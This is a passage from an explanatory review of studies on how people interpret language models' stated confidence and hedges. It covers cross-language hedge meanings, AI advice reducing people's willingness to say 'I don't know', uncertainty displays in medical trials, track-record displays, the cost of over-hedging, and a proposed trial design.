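Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The comparison is probably harsher than it would be in normal use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, which makes it easier for internal confidence to rank the answers. This choice also meant that the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so people used to better performance could reasonably have expected more.

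The other 179 participants read explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their estimates rose and fell with the stated confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Both figures are low because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence.

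Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer with low confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. This only simulates a model with accurate hedges, since no participant used one. People who used such a model might learn to rely on its hedges more.

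Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's, and these were no more accurate in the subset with matching hedges. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Few of them knew the subjects, so someone who correctly doubted an answer usually had no better one to give. A hedge is more likely to help a reader who can look the answer up, ask an expert or decline to answer.

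### Hedges in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues measured how much the meaning of hedges such as "probably" varies. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and chose 80 in each language. Up to ten native speakers per language gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the model seemed to think each answer was. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi. In English, the average bounds across hedges were 39% and 61%.

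Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others to phrases meant to express very little confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to phrases meant to express a lot. Some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote them in each language and may have made some stronger than others. The results may also understate disagreement among speakers of the same language. The researchers' attention check removed people who gave a confident phrase a lower bound under 40% or an unconfident phrase an upper bound over 60%, which could exclude careful readers with unusual interpretations.

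When the models wrote freely, the calibration error was 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probabilities. So even a reader who interpreted every hedge as the annotators did would often be misled.

Instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between samples, although both of these became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tuning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more useful to readers while making the other two measures less accurate as probabilities. Calibration was also significantly better in English than in every other language tested except French, which puts readers of those other languages at a disadvantage.

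### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how access to AI advice affects whether people answer a question at all. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so participants who followed its advice were relying on an unreliable tool, though they had no way of knowing this in advance.

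In the first experiment, participants could put each question to the live model. The second used recorded wrong answers instead. The third and fourth added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people declined:

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
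|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live advice | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded advice | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Money | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Money, with reminders | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic advice | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with advice must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without advice or money at stake rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and those with advice averaged 75.9.

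Payments made people somewhat more careful. In the first experiment with payments, people asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. But they still answered far too often, since the payment rule made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People with advice declined 2% of the questions and got 81% wrong, losing an average of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without advice lost about 8 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

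None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded, so they provide only indirect evidence about stated confidence. A well-calibrated model would have hedged or declined on most of these questions, but nobody tested whether that would have restored people's willingness to say "I don't know". It might have, because people can decline to answer without knowing anything about films. The results suggest that a hedge would have to overcome a strong tendency to use whatever answer is available, though Marcoccia and colleagues note that this tendency may differ when the advice is usually right.

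### Trials that vary the confidence people see

Small differences in the wording of a hedge can affect how people respond to it. *I'm Not Sure, But…*, as cited by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective.

In their own trial, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or colours marking words with low token probability. Everyone could search the web or follow links.

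A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to disagree with the model. Scores for each step had the same effects and also led people to check other sources less, perhaps because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. Coloured words made people agree with the model more. No display reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not correct the model's stated confidence, even when it was too high for a wrong answer. The trial is therefore a fair test of what users might see today, but not of well-calibrated confidence.

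Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were about 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

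The evidence from medicine is thin. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an image classifier that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians trusted the classifier less, agreed with it less often and took longer when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they trusted it more but made less accurate diagnoses, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. The sample was small, and every clinician used the versions of the system in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Images that produced low confidence may also have been harder for the clinicians to diagnose.

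Some doctors instead rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists changed a wrong decision after correct AI advice in only 10% of cases, and kept a correct decision after wrong advice in 86%. More hedging by the AI would probably help them little, but a well-founded statement of high confidence might persuade them to reconsider.

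How people respond to advice also depends on how sure they already are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people, in which participants who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when most confident. The same hedge from an AI could therefore change one reader's decision but not another's.

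### Confidence compared with a record on similar cases

A system can also show how often it has been right on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this with a confidence score in a trial with 272 people, who judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a conventional classifier, not a language model, and its suggestions were right 80% of the time. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right:

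| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw the confidence score or the record on similar cases did significantly better than people working without AI. These groups also did slightly better than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some of its errors without rejecting as many correct suggestions.

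Behzad and colleagues had arranged for the extra information to be misleading in half of the AI's errors. This makes it possible to see what people did with good and bad reports. The table compares their odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its suggestion:

| AI's suggestion | With confidence | With record |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
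| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

People acted on both kinds of figure, which helped them when the figure was accurate and harmed them when it was too high. The record seemed to do less harm when the AI made confident errors, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to argue that physicians should see a system's record on similar cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The trial's results don't support that description, because people who saw the record followed such errors more often than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. The participants were also members of the public, and physicians may respond differently.

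There is still a good argument for showing people an AI's record of accuracy on similar cases. The record comes from checked outcomes, so a model's exaggerated claims cannot inflate it. But someone has to decide which cases count as similar, and a new kind of question has no record. In the trial, the classifier that grouped the cases predicted whether the AI would be right with only 66% accuracy. If a language model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, recalibrating it on past results could combine the advantages of stated confidence and a record.

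### The cost of hedging too often

If a model hedges often, many of its hedged answers will be correct. Suppose the simulated model from Yona and colleagues, which gets 25% of its answers wrong, gives 1,000 answers. Instead of withholding the least confident ones, it hedges them until only 5% of the unhedged answers are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, it would hedge about 621 answers, and a reader who ignored them all would lose 390 correct ones.

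Checking the hedged answers avoids that loss but takes time. Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 point and always finds an error, while accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10. The total penalty would be 2,500 points for accepting everything, 1,000 for checking everything, and 811 for checking only the hedged answers (621 for the checks and 190 for the 19 errors that remain). With an AUROC of 0.85, the model could reach the same 5% error rate with fewer hedges, and the total would fall to about 716.

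If the loss from a wrong answer is only 2, however, the total loss is 500 from accepting everything and 659 from checking the hedged answers. The right amount of hedging therefore depends on what the reader stands to lose, and the model often lacks that information. A numerical confidence score would let readers choose their own threshold, but only if the score is more reliable than most models' scores have been. Hedging every answer would be the worst policy for readers who want to save time, since they would again have to check everything or nothing.

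### A trial that would settle the point

The most useful trial would give people the same answers from a current model and vary only the information shown with them. One group would see only the answers, a second would also see the model's stated confidence, a third a recalibrated version of that confidence, and a fourth the model's record on similar questions. A fifth group would see the recalibrated figures shuffled among the answers, so the average would be the same but the figures wouldn't indicate which answers were wrong. If the shuffled figures helped as much as the accurate ones, the benefit would come from making people more cautious in general.

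Participants in a trial should be able to check an answer or decline to give one, with a realistic penalty for either, and should also be penalized for errors. The model should be right about as often as it is in normal use, because people who mostly see wrong answers may learn to distrust it. The trial should include both experts and the public, and run long enough for people to learn how reliable the confidence figures are. Researchers should record how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, as well as their overall score after the penalty for checking.

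Such a trial would need to be much larger than most so far. Given the variation in scores that Behzad and colleagues found, detecting a difference of two percentage points between two groups would take about 320 people in each, compared with roughly 50 in their trial. If people did better with accurate figures than with shuffled ones, developers would have good reason to improve models' stated confidence. If not, developers should let software use the confidence to send doubtful answers to a reviewer, instead of expecting readers to act on it.
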